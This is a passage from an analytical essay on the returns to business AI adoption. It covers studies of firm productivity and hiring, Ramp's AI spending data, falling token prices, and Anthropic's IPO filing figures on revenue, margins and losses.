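The comparison is fairly convincing. Workplaces with different chatbot policies had been on similar paths before ChatGPT. More productive firms were slightly more likely to encourage chatbots, but observable firm characteristics explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations. Unobserved good management would normally make adopters look better, so it might hide a loss from AI but not a gain.

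Still, an unchanged wage bill doesn't rule out a good return. The $50-an-hour employee in the earlier example costs $92,000 for 46 forty-hour weeks. A 1% saving, or $920, would be too small for this study to detect, but would pay for a $360 Copilot licence two and a half times over. Humlum and Vestergaard also couldn't check for extra sales, because their data on firms' revenue ended in 2022.

### Hiring at American firms that buy AI

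*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) combines Ramp's payment data with employment histories that Revelio Labs collects from online professional profiles. The records cover 21,559 American firms from January 2021 to February 2026. A firm counts as an adopter once it has spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. Heavy spenders are roughly the top third of adopters by AI spending per employee in those first three months.

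| | Never adopted | Light spenders | Heavy spenders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of firms | 15,926 | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Monthly AI spending per employee | – | $2.78 | $33.67 |
| Median headcount growth in the year before adoption (for firms that never adopted, the year to December 2024) | 1.6% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Change in headcount after adoption | – | Not significant | +10.2% |

Kharazian and colleagues compared each AI adopter with firms that later spent at a similar level but had not yet started. A comparison with firms that never bought AI would not have isolated AI's effect, because heavy spenders had been growing more than five times as fast as those firms. Over the two years after adoption, heavy spenders employed on average 10.2% more people than the comparison group, and 12% more in entry-level jobs. The gap opened after about six months and kept widening.

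This method removes only part of the problem. Heavy spenders' headcount had already differed significantly from the comparison group's in three of the 11 earlier months the researchers checked. Chance alone would usually produce one such month or none.

The amounts of money are also hard to reconcile with AI causing the growth in staff. The average heavy spender had 27 employees, so its initial AI bill was about $900 a month. Increasing staff by 10% at that group's average salary costs about $28,000 a month. AI spending rose later, and a small purchase can occasionally transform a small firm, but it is more likely that something else led these firms both to buy AI and to hire. About 34% of adopters had venture capital backing, compared with 9.5% of firms that never adopted, and a start-up that has just raised money may buy AI tools and hire people in the same year. Comparing it with later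 adopters doesn't remove the effect of funding if those firms adopt later because they raise money later, and the main estimate adjusts only for industry.

More staff is a cost rather than a return, and the data include neither sales nor profit. In *Does AI eliminate jobs?*, Kharazian (2026), Ramp's lead economist, advises business owners who have tried AI without seeing gains to "keep at it". The study can't support that advice, because it doesn't measure whether the firms that kept using AI made money. It does provide evidence against the idea that heavy use of AI quickly leads firms to cut jobs, as do the Danish records.

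### Productivity at European firms

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro et al., 2026) estimates that AI raised labour productivity, or output per worker, by 4% at European firms without reducing employment. The data cover more than 12,000 non-financial firms. About 800 of them are American, according to heise's *Economically significant*, and these are central to the method.

Aldasoro and colleagues use an instrumental variable, a factor that affects whether a firm uses AI but has no other connection to its productivity. They match each European firm with American firms of the same industry and size that have similar investment, management and finance. They then use the American firms' rate of AI adoption to predict the European firm's. An unusually good manager at a European firm can't change how many American firms use AI, so this method removes the most obvious source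 of bias.

However, American firms in an industry may adopt AI because something else, such as cheaper cloud computing, is making the whole industry more productive. European firms in the same industry would benefit from that with or without AI, and the estimate would count their gain as an effect of AI. The estimate also includes older kinds of AI, because five years of data published in January 2026 must begin before ChatGPT existed.

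Even if AI caused the 4% gain, that figure measures output per worker, not return on investment. Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the gain to capital deepening, meaning that each worker has more equipment and software. If capital accounts for a third of a firm's costs, giving each worker 12% more of it would typically raise output per worker by about 4%, even with no improvement in efficiency. Whether the owners profit depends on what the extra capital cost. The gains were concentrated in medium and large firms, which can spread that cost over more output.

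### Sales and profits

Fewer studies measure sales or profits directly. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports that deep adoption of AI among these large American companies rose from 1% in 2022 to 5.7% in 2025, but found no significant link between adoption and revenue per employee. The study doesn't separate cause from effect, and with so few deep adopters it could easily miss a gain of a few per cent. Randomised experiments can give a company a clearer answer. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in experiments at one online retailer, the effect of AI on sales ranged from nothing to 16.3%, depending on where the retailer used it.

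*The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of 809 American financial institutions, estimates that adopting generative AI lowered banks' return on equity (yearly profit as a percentage of shareholders' capital) by 4.28 percentage points. It compares adopters with banks that didn't adopt, weighting the latter so that the two groups' past results are similar. The study treats the fall as the early cost of a worthwhile investment.

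That interpretation requires AI to be very expensive. A bank with $10 billion of equity and 20,000 employees would lose $428 million a year, or about $21,000 per employee. The larger firms in Baslandze and colleagues' survey planned to spend a median of $258 per employee on AI in 2026. Unless banks spend around 80 times as much, something else probably caused most of the fall. The rise in interest rates from 2022, which hurt some banks much more than others, may have contributed.

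### Why productivity might fall before it rises

Many economists expect weak results at this stage because of the productivity J-curve. Firms first have to reorganise to use a new technology, and accounts don't record most of that effort as investment. Measured productivity therefore dips before it rises.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees who produce $20 million of output a year. It buys AI, and five employees spend a year redesigning workflows, cleaning up data and training colleagues. Output falls to $19 million for the same hours, so measured productivity falls by 5%. The firm's accounts would record a $1 million machine as an asset, but they record the five employees' wages only as an expense. The next year the five return to their usual jobs, everyone produces 4% more than before, and output reaches $20.8 million. The firm gave up $1 million of output once to gain $800,000 a year, but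 the project would look like a failure to anyone who measured only the first year.

Electric motors are the usual historical example of a long delay between adopting a technology and benefiting from it. The economist Paul David made the example famous in 1990. Factories that replaced a steam engine with one large motor, but kept the old shafts and belts, gained little. Gains were much larger once each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, often in new single-storey buildings. In the United States this took until the 1920s, about 40 years after the first public power stations. The example shows that a long delay is possible, but a technology that will never pay off also has disappointing results at first.

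The most detailed evidence of a J-curve for AI comes from American factories. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses Census Bureau surveys for 2017 and 2021, before generative AI became widespread. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (2026), by the same team, reports that 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021. Plants whose AI use was more intensive by one standard deviation, a measure of how much plants differ, were 1.33% less productive, after accounting for their labour, equipment and other inputs.

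McElheran and colleagues estimated a productivity loss of about 44% using an instrumental variable, which was whether a plant named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier to using AI. They apply this estimate only to plants whose use of AI depended on having that expertise, and don't consider it typical. The estimate is valid only if AI expertise is linked to productivity solely through AI use, which nobody can test directly.

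Even the 1.33% may overstate the loss, because some struggling plants may have turned to AI for help, and the comparison would then attribute their existing problems to AI. In this sample, plants' earlier growth and productivity had either no significant link to AI use in 2021 or a negative one. This differs from the usual pattern, in which good firms adopt first and make AI look better than it is.

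McElheran and colleagues conclude that the dip in productivity at plants that used AI was mostly real disruption, and not just investment missing from the accounts. Direct signs of disruption are the more persuasive evidence. These plants held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. Some older plants also abandoned management practices that had worked well, which accounted for about half of their productivity loss.

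The later rise is less certain. Among younger plants, those that used AI more intensively had about 2% higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. But the researchers could follow only firms that survived, so the average leaves out the losses of any firms that AI helped put out of business. The data also don't include the year each plant adopted AI, so the researchers can't tell how long the dip lasted.

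The J-curve theory predicts losses now and gains later, so its supporters can use it to explain away almost any bad result. They should say in advance what evidence would count against it. Firms that adopted generative AI in 2023 have had three years to reorganise. The J-curve is the wrong explanation for their results if, by 2028, they have stopped spending on reorganisation but are still no more productive than similar firms that adopted late or never, even when the comparison includes firms that closed.

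The theory also implies that the dip should be deepest at the firms that reorganised most. A firm that only bought licences has made little hidden investment, so such investment can explain little of its poor results. In the Danish survey, about 18% of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted the tools had taken on new tasks because of them. About a quarter of all new AI tasks involved fitting the tools into existing work. These tasks represent some hidden investment, but most users reported none.

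### National productivity

Output per hour at American businesses outside farming rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent from third quarter 2025*. Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that productivity has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019.

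Growth is therefore faster than in the 2010s, but the faster period began three years before ChatGPT's release, and growth in the latest year was slightly below that period's average. AI may have kept growth from slowing, but nobody can observe how fast the United States would have grown without it.

A single quarter of US productivity growth is a poor guide to AI's effect. Reuters' *US third-quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* (2026) linked annualised growth of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025 to heavy investment in AI. Quartz (2026) reported growth of 0.3% in the first quarter of 2026, revised down from a first estimate of 0.8%. Growth was back up to 3.6% by the third quarter of 2026.

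### Why building data centres raises GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) counts new buildings and equipment as output when companies build or install them, whether or not they ever earn a return. Suppose a cloud company spends $10 billion on an American data centre, including $6 billion on imported equipment. The imports are another country's output, so American GDP rises by the other $4 billion, even if the building stands empty. GDP also doesn't subtract depreciation, so the company could later write off the whole data centre without reducing GDP. Productivity rises by less than GDP because building the data centre also adds to the hours worked.

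A customer's spending on AI is counted differently. When the insurer pays $1 million for its claims program, national accountants would normally treat the payment as a cost of producing insurance. The suppliers' contribution to GDP rises by $1 million and the insurer's falls by the same amount. Total GDP grows only if the insurer produces more, or if the labour it saves produces something elsewhere. A construction boom can therefore lift GDP for years before anyone knows whether customers benefit.

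### How large gains must be to show up

AI's contribution to national productivity growth is roughly the average gain at firms that benefit from it, multiplied by those firms' share of the economy. A small contribution is hard to detect because productivity estimates are often revised. In early 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year, mainly because people had worked fewer hours in 2024 and 2025 than it had previously estimated. An extra 0.2 percentage points in one year could not be distinguished from such revisions, and even 0.5 points would be hard to attribute to AI.

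If workers at all firms produce the same amount, firms that gain from AI would need these increases in productivity within a single year:

| Share of workers at firms that gain | To add 0.2 points | To add 0.5 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| 32% | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| 78% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

The 32% figure is the Census Bureau's measure of the share of American employment at firms that use AI, which Kharazian and colleagues cite. The 78% figure comes from Yotzov and colleagues' survey. The share of employment at firms that gain from AI could be lower than either figure.

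American executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported a 0.24% productivity gain over three years. That is less than 0.1 percentage points a year across the economy, far too little to detect in national statistics. The 4% gain that Aldasoro and colleagues estimate for Europe would be easier to detect. If firms employing 32% of American workers gained that much, national productivity would rise by 1.3% in total. Spread over three years, that is about 0.4 points a year, but spread over ten it would be too small to distinguish from normal variation.

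Customers could also earn high returns without visibly affecting these statistics. Suppose that firms employing 32% of American workers gave a quarter of their staff the assistant from the 500-employee example, and turned half of the two hours a week it saves each user into additional output. Each user would produce 2.5% more, and national productivity would rise by 0.2% (0.32 × 0.25 × 2.5%). The employers would earn a 74% return in the first year, but the national gain would be about the size of a correction to the count of hours worked.

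## What customers pay and how much value they keep

Companies' purchases may reveal returns that are too small to show up in national statistics. A company that pays $1,000 a month for an AI product presumably expects it to be worth at least that much. If it is still paying a year later, it can judge the product from its own experience as well as the seller's promises. Payments are also harder to fake than survey answers, because an executive can overrate AI in a survey without losing anything.

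Even when this argument holds, it gives only a minimum for how much a customer gains. At a price of $1,000 a month, a company that gains $1,001 a month pays the same as one that gains $10,000.

### Reasons to pay for something that isn't worth it

Some companies pay for a product to find out whether it works. That can be sensible even if it doesn't work, but then the payment shows only that the company wanted to test it. Total spending can keep rising for years, even as failed trials end, if new companies keep starting trials.

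Others pay because they fear falling behind. *Are we in an AI bubble?*, by Ramp Economics Lab, the research team of the corporate card company Ramp, gives three reasons why companies keep their AI subscriptions: the products have improved, they now fit companies' needs more closely, and investors, executives and advisers expect companies to spend money on AI. A manager who buys AI to satisfy the board benefits from the purchase, but that benefit won't appear in the company's profit.

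Targets for AI use can also inflate spending. Amazon employees climbed the company's leaderboard for token use by giving AI throwaway tasks, according to Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026). AI developers that bill by the token have a reason to encourage this kind of use. In Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026), Ramp's economist Kharazian argues that Anthropic has an incentive to steer users towards expensive models even when cheaper ones would do.

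Some buyers are spending their investors' money. In July 2026, the median company with venture capital backing spent $76.29 per employee on AI, compared with $8.00 at companies with neither venture capital nor private equity backing, according to the summer edition of Ramp's *Business Spending Report* (2026). A start-up can keep paying for AI until its funding runs out, even if it earns nothing from the AI.

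The spring edition of Ramp's *Business Spending Report* (2026) found that the top quarter of AI spenders more than doubled their revenue between November 2022 and December 2025, while businesses that spent nothing on AI grew theirs by 15%. Ramp says the two groups had grown at similar rates before ChatGPT. But as in Ramp's study of hiring, new venture funding may explain both the AI spending and the growth.

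### Who pays, and how much

Ramp publishes the most detailed payment data, drawn from the card and bill payments of more than 85,000 American businesses. Ramp reports that 55.9% of them paid for AI in September 2026, up 12.1 percentage points from a year earlier. The share rose to 56.8% in October (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*).

These businesses are not typical. Ramp describes its customers as more "tech-forward" than other American firms. In July, its adoption rate was 55.7%, while the national rate in the Census Bureau's survey was 21.6%. Ramp's figure also misses free tools and, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), AI features built into other software. Part of any change in Ramp's rate may come from which businesses joined, since its reports covered about 50,000 businesses in spring 2026 and 85,000 by autumn. Ramp also sells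 software for controlling AI costs, so it has an interest in companies worrying about them.

The amounts vary far more than the adoption rate suggests. These are the medians for October among firms that pay for AI:

| Group | AI spending per employee per month | Change from September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All paying firms | $16.32 | +$0.93 |
| Top 10% of spenders | $801 | Roughly flat |
| Top 1% of spenders | $10,200 | +9% |

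If an hour of an employee's time costs $50, the median firm breaks even if each employee saves 20 minutes a month and uses that time productively. Many firms wouldn't bother to cancel such a small bill, so paying it is weak evidence that they get value from it. At the top 1%, breaking even would take 204 saved hours per employee each month, more than a full-time job, so only work that employees could not have done themselves would justify the bill.

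Kharazian estimates that the 1% of businesses that spend the most provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from businesses. Among Ramp's customers, that 1% is between 480 and 850 firms, depending on whether it refers to paying firms or to all of them. Most are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Ramp has data only on its own customers' payments, so applying the 80% figure to the developers' other business customers is a guess. The developers' own accounts are a better source on how much they depend on a few buyers.

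If the estimate is right, a 10% spending cut by the top 1% of firms would reduce business revenue by 8%, and all other firms together would have to spend 40% more to make up for it. The adoption rate would hardly change in either case. Most of the firms it counts have small bills, so its steady rise since 2023 is weak evidence of whether revenue will grow.

Spending is also concentrated in engineering teams, which accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer service is the main new source of growth, and its share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3%. Kharazian doubts that it will enrich the developers as coding did, because a customer service chatbot can often use a cheap, fast model.

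### The summer slowdown

Companies' average monthly spending on tokens rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026, or about 24% a month, according to Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown*. By the summer, many buyers were alarmed at the cost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this concern "the most fair criticism of AI so far", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token spending stayed flat in August and September while token use kept rising, which Kharazian said had never happened before.

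The most alarming figure concerned the top 1% of firms. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported that their median spending per employee fell by 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205. It also warned that many engineers take August off, and that figures for such a small group are volatile and subject to revision. The revisions turned out to be larger than the cut:

| Month (2026) | Top 1%, as first published | After revision |
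| --- | --- | --- |
| July | $7,400 | $7,976 |
| August | $7,205 | $8,568 |
| September | $9,568 | About $9,400 |
| October | $10,200 | – |

The revised August figure is higher than the July figure that Ramp had compared it with. There may still have been a cut, because Ramp may have revised the July figure again too. As late as 4 November, SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reported that Ramp's data showed the heaviest spenders peaking in July. The table also compares groups rather than individual firms. If Ramp redraws the top 1% each month, a firm that halves its spending drops out of the group, and the median doesn't reflect its full cut.

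Total AI spending on Ramp recovered modestly in October, rising 1.65% to a new peak. At that pace, it would compound to about 22% over a year, which is ordinary growth for a successful software product but far below the earlier rate of 24% a month.

The slowdown in AI spending is an encouraging sign about customer value. From May onwards, companies began checking whether their AI spending was worth it. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon and Meta dropped their leaderboards and Microsoft cancelled subscriptions to Claude Code. Spending levelled off for two months and then edged up, while companies used more tokens than before. If most of the spending had been waste, it should have fallen sharply. The pattern doesn't rule out waste among start-ups with plenty of cash, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies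 were buying AI mainly to look modern.

### Whether customers stay

A renewal is better evidence of value than a first purchase, but little data on renewals is public. Ramp Economics Lab found that barely half of the companies that subscribed to an AI product in 2022 were still subscribed at the end of that year. By 2024, the share was above 80%. The average AI contract grew from about $39,000 in 2023 to $530,000 in 2025, and Ramp says it reached $1 million in 2026.

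Retention until December is a rough measure. A company that signs a one-year contract in March usually can't leave before the year ends, even if it is disappointed, so the rate would rise if annual contracts became more common. A company that signs in November has to stay only a month to count as retained. One that cuts its licences from 500 to 50 still counts as a subscriber, and a customer billed by the token can stop using a product without cancelling anything. A more useful figure would be how much last year's customers spend this year, counting those who left as zero.

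Companies appear to be committed to using AI but willing to switch developers. Kharazian told Phillips that spending is "not particularly sticky" and that a new model can move billions of dollars from one provider to another within a month. Among firms that track tokens with Ramp's software, Anthropic's share of spending rose from 51.3% to 60.5% in the four weeks to 23 October, while OpenAI's fell from 44.2% to 35.1%. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* found that the heaviest spenders already use several vendors, which makes switching easy. Being able to switch benefits customers even if they never do, because it limits what a developer can charge.

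### Do AI agents take Sundays off?

Payment data can also give clues about how companies use AI. If agents worked around the clock without supervision, Sunday would account for one-seventh (14.3%) of the week's tokens. But *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens and Kharazian, 2026) reports that Sunday's share was 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, down from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025. Sunday's share of ordinary card transactions was almost the same, at 6.5%. Stevens and Kharazian conclude that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

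The figures limit how much of these firms' AI use could come from agents that run evenly through the week. If people and the agents they supervise used no tokens on Sundays, nonstop agents would account for all of Sunday's 6.3% share, and for seven times that, or 44%, of the week's tokens. If people and supervised agents used even 2% of their weekly tokens on Sundays, the limit would drop to about 35%. Nonstop agents could therefore account for a large minority of the tokens used at these firms, but not a majority.

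The data can't show whether agents work unsupervised during the week. A commenter on Kharazian's newsletter pointed out that customers send most of their requests on weekdays. Even an agent that closed every request without human help would therefore be busiest on those days. To find out who supervises the work, Ramp would need to know who started each task and who checked the result.

Companies probably used more AI on Sundays even though Sunday's share of weekly use fell from 9.8% to 6.3%. Sunday use grew if weekly use grew by more than 56% over the same period, which is likely, since token volume rose by 37% in four weeks this autumn. The share may have fallen partly because early users included more start-ups whose engineers worked at weekends.

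If a person has to start and check most AI tasks, a customer's return still depends on how employees use their time, and spending on AI can grow only as fast as employees find work to hand over. The delays in code review that Chen and Stratton found would then limit vendors' token sales as well as the amount of software customers finish.

### Two customers and their vendor

Even perfect data on payments would not reveal how the gains from AI are divided. Suppose a vendor charges two customers $20 each:

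| | Customer A | Customer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of the product to the customer | $100 | $10 |
| Price | $20 | $20 |
| Customer's ROI | 400% | −50% |
| Vendor's cost of serving the customer | $25 | $5 |
| Vendor's profit | −$5 | $15 |

Both customers add $20 to the vendor's revenue. A gets an excellent return but uses the product so heavily that the vendor loses money on it. The vendor profits from B only until B notices that it is paying twice what the product is worth to it. If B then leaves and A stays, the vendor loses money on its one remaining customer.

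In both cases, a different price would leave the customer and the vendor better off than no deal. That price could be anything between $25 and $100 for A, and between $5 and $10 for B. The vendor would like to charge A $60 and B $8, but it rarely knows what each customer gains. Billing by the token helps, because A would pay more for its heavier use. Billing by result could help further. Roytburg reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wants business customers to pay only for completed work. That would protect a customer like B from paying for failures, and could let OpenAI charge more for the most valuable tasks.

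Whether the vendor can raise A's price depends on its rivals. If another developer offers an equivalent product for $20, perhaps because its investors are covering the losses, A will switch. Customers can therefore earn very high returns as long as investors subsidise prices, but those returns would shrink if prices had to rise.

### How much of the value customers keep

Few estimates of customer surplus cover businesses. One exception is Ramp's spring report on companies that replaced freelancers with AI. The median company cut its costs by 70%. If the AI did the same work equally well, the company got $100 worth of work for $30, an ROI of 233%. But some of that freelance work may no longer have been needed, and the $30 leaves out the time employees spend instructing the AI and checking its output.

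Estimates for consumers are larger and less relevant. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts American consumers' surplus from generative AI at $172 billion a year by early 2026. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson earlier estimated $97 billion for 2024 by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. This method can value free products, which sales figures can't, but people are not used to putting a price on going without something. The result also describes individuals, many of whom pay nothing, and can't be added to companies' profits.

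Historically, customers have kept nearly all the value of new technology. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the US economy captured only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, in profits above a normal return. Most of the rest went to customers as rivals copied the innovations and prices fell. At that rate, an innovation has to create about $45 of value for the innovator to earn one dollar of extra profit. The 2.2% is an economy-wide average, and some software companies have kept far more. Model developers might too, if training a leading model stays so expensive that few rivals can afford it.

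### Falling token prices

So far, competition among developers has favoured customers. The average price that businesses on Ramp paid OpenAI and Anthropic fell from a peak of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to 68 cents in early September, and to 56 cents in the week ending 23 October. Phillips reports that a separate index by the data company Silicon Data fell by 54% between late May and October.

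The fall in price has several causes, and not all of them mean that customers get more for their money. Developers have cut list prices, by 80% in the case of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Customers have also moved to cheaper models, which lowers the average price. A company that buys half its tokens at $2 per million and half at 50 cents pays an average of $1.25. If it buys one-fifth at $2 and four-fifths at 50 cents, it pays 80 cents, but only because more of its tokens come from the cheaper model. Caching lowers the average too, because agents repeatedly send the model much of the same material during a long task, and developers charge less for tokens they have already processed and stored. More cached tokens can make both the fall in price and the rise in volume overstate the change in useful work.

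There are some limits to what customers will pay for quality. In its first month, Anthropic's Fable 5 made up only 6% of the Anthropic tokens that businesses bought, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. It was the best model available but cost about twice as much per token as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One reason may be that, as Hua found, Fable 5 users did not get significantly more code accepted. Still, leading models accounted for 69.5% of spending in October, slightly more than in September.

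Open-weight models also push prices down. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with suitable computers can run the model. Many hosts can then offer the same model, and competition pushes its price towards the cost of computing. Suppose a host charges 30 cents for a job worth $1 to the customer, who keeps 70 cents of that value. If a closed model does the job slightly better, making it worth $1.10, its developer can charge at most 40 cents, because above that price the customer would keep more by using the open model.

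The open model can hold the price down in this way even if the customer never switches to it. That matters because, as of the September index, only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp used platforms that serve open models. Silicon Data's head of research attributes part of the fall in token prices to customers switching to open models. Switching can't directly explain the fall in Ramp's index, which covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, but the threat of it may have contributed to their price cuts. The two companies also compete fiercely and would probably have cut prices anyway.

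### When cheaper tokens raise total spending

Many investors are relaxed about falling prices because of the Jevons paradox. In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because steam power would become worthwhile for more purposes. Cheaper tokens could likewise lead companies to use AI for jobs that were too expensive to automate.

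More use isn't enough to raise spending, however. When the price halves, customers must buy more than twice as many tokens. Suppose a company buys 10 billion tokens a month at $1 per million, and computing costs the developer 30 cents per million:

| | Price per million | Tokens bought | Customer pays | Left for the developer after computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the price cut | $1.00 | 10 billion | $10,000 | $7,000 |
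| After, with a weak response | $0.50 | 15 billion | $7,500 | $3,000 |
| After, with a strong response | $0.50 | 25 billion | $12,500 | $5,000 |

The customer gains in both cases, saving $5,000 on the tokens it was already buying and getting some benefit from the new ones. With the strong response, the developer's revenue rises by 25%, but it has less left after costs than before unless those costs fall too. If computing dropped to 15 cents per million tokens, it would have $8,750 left.

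As prices have fallen, businesses have increased their usage by roughly enough to keep spending level. In August and September, the extra volume only just made up for lower prices. In the four weeks to 23 October, the average price in Ramp's token-tracking sample fell by about 21%, so volume had to grow by 26% to keep spending level. It grew by 37%, and spending rose by 8.9%. This sample leans towards technology companies, and the broader index grew by only 1.65% in October.

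New uses could raise or lower spending. Kharazian (2026) notes in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* that image and video generation costs much more than text, but so far companies use it mostly for advertising and social media. In a March survey, the Atlanta Fed (2026), a regional branch of the US central bank, found that firms planned to spend much more on AI, so the growth was not confined to Ramp's customers. Those plans predate the summer's price cuts, and a company that planned to double its spending may now be able to get the AI it wanted for its old budget.

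## The accounts of AI vendors and where their revenue comes from

Unlike Ramp's payment records, the developers' accounts cover every customer and include costs, so they are evidence of whether selling AI makes money.

Anthropic's accounts are more reliable than OpenAI's because Anthropic published a prospectus in October 2026, and American law lets investors sue a company over false statements in its prospectus. Anthropic's figures for 2026 are still unaudited, however (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). OpenAI is private, so outsiders rely on reporters who have seen its documents or spoken to people who know its results.

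### Anthropic's revenue and operating result

Anthropic's annual revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026 it was $33.2 billion. The quarterly figures below come from Rijo, Fortune (2026) and two reports by Nolan on the filings, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026) and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The first quarter's costs are the half-year total minus the second quarter's.

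| 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth from the previous quarter | 132% | 144% | 47% |
| Operating costs | $6.4 billion | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −13% | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter, and it was more than the $559 million the company had projected, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Operating profit is revenue minus the cost of running the business, including research.

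Anthropic attributes the third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing bought under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year deals, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. The company would have broken even if the short-term computing had cost 12% less.

The adjusted margin excludes the donations and the shares Anthropic gives its staff as pay. Excluding the donations is reasonable when judging whether AI sells at a profit. Excluding share-based pay is harder to justify, because without the shares the company would have to pay its researchers more cash. With the donations excluded and share-based pay counted as an expense, third-quarter profit was about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue.

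Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%, so they explain little of the slowdown. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is nearing saturation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts more weight on a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with rivals', and expects growth to pick up again. Sacra estimates that annualised revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October. That 23% growth is evidence against both saturation and a quick return to the earlier pace.

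### Why the net loss is so much larger

Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, three times its revenue. An accounting adjustment related to its financing made up $94 billion of that loss, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

The adjustment concerns convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a lender provides $1 billion and can convert the loan into 10 million shares, worth $100 each at the time. If the shares rise to $400, the lender's claim is worth $4 billion. A company that reports the notes at their current value must record a $3 billion loss, although it has paid no cash. Once the lender converts, the debt disappears and further rises in the share price cause no more losses.

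A company with notes like these therefore reports larger losses as investors become more optimistic about it. The loss reflects a real cost to the earlier shareholders, who have given up shares worth $4 billion in return for $1 billion, but it doesn't show whether the company's products make money. Anthropic's operating losses over the nine months were only about $1.3 billion.

### Gross margin and cash flow

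Anthropic's gross margin was about 85% in the first half of 2026, so it spent about 15 cents on average to serve each dollar of sales. This is evidence against the common criticism that developers charge less for tokens than they cost to produce. Anthropic may still lose money on some customers with flat subscriptions.

The margin looks very different if research counts as a cost of staying in business. Kahn reports that Anthropic also spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in those six months. That figure probably includes researchers' pay, because otherwise computing alone would have exceeded the company's entire operating costs in the first quarter. Subtracting it leaves 26% of revenue:

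| Share of research spending treated as a cost of current sales | Left from $16.3 billion of revenue | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $13.9 billion | 85% |
| Half | $9.0 billion | 55% |
| All | $4.2 billion | 26% |

Falling prices would hurt the bottom row most. If Anthropic had sold the same tokens at half the price, it would have had $5.7 billion left after paying to serve customers, far less than it spent on research. It would have needed to sell more tokens, spend less on research or raise the difference from investors.

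*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's operations generated $3.93 billion in cash in the first half. After only $482 million of capital spending, its free cash flow was about $3.45 billion. About half of the gap between its operating cash flow and its $693 million operating loss comes from non-cash expenses for share-based pay and donations.

Free cash flow also makes Anthropic's finances look better than they are, because the company has mostly rented its computing power. The cloud companies bought the chips, so the spending appeared in their accounts. Tully reports that Anthropic now plans to buy some chips itself, which would lower its free cash flow even if its customers paid as much as before.

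### The customers behind Anthropic's revenue

Five customers brought in about 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8.3 billion. Losing an average one of them would reduce Anthropic's revenue by about 5%. Young suppliers often depend on a few large customers, but this is a risk for Anthropic because most of its customers can leave at short notice.

The rest of the customer base has grown quickly. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to more than 11,900 in September 2026. More than 1,900 of these spent over $1 million, and about 250 spent over $10 million.

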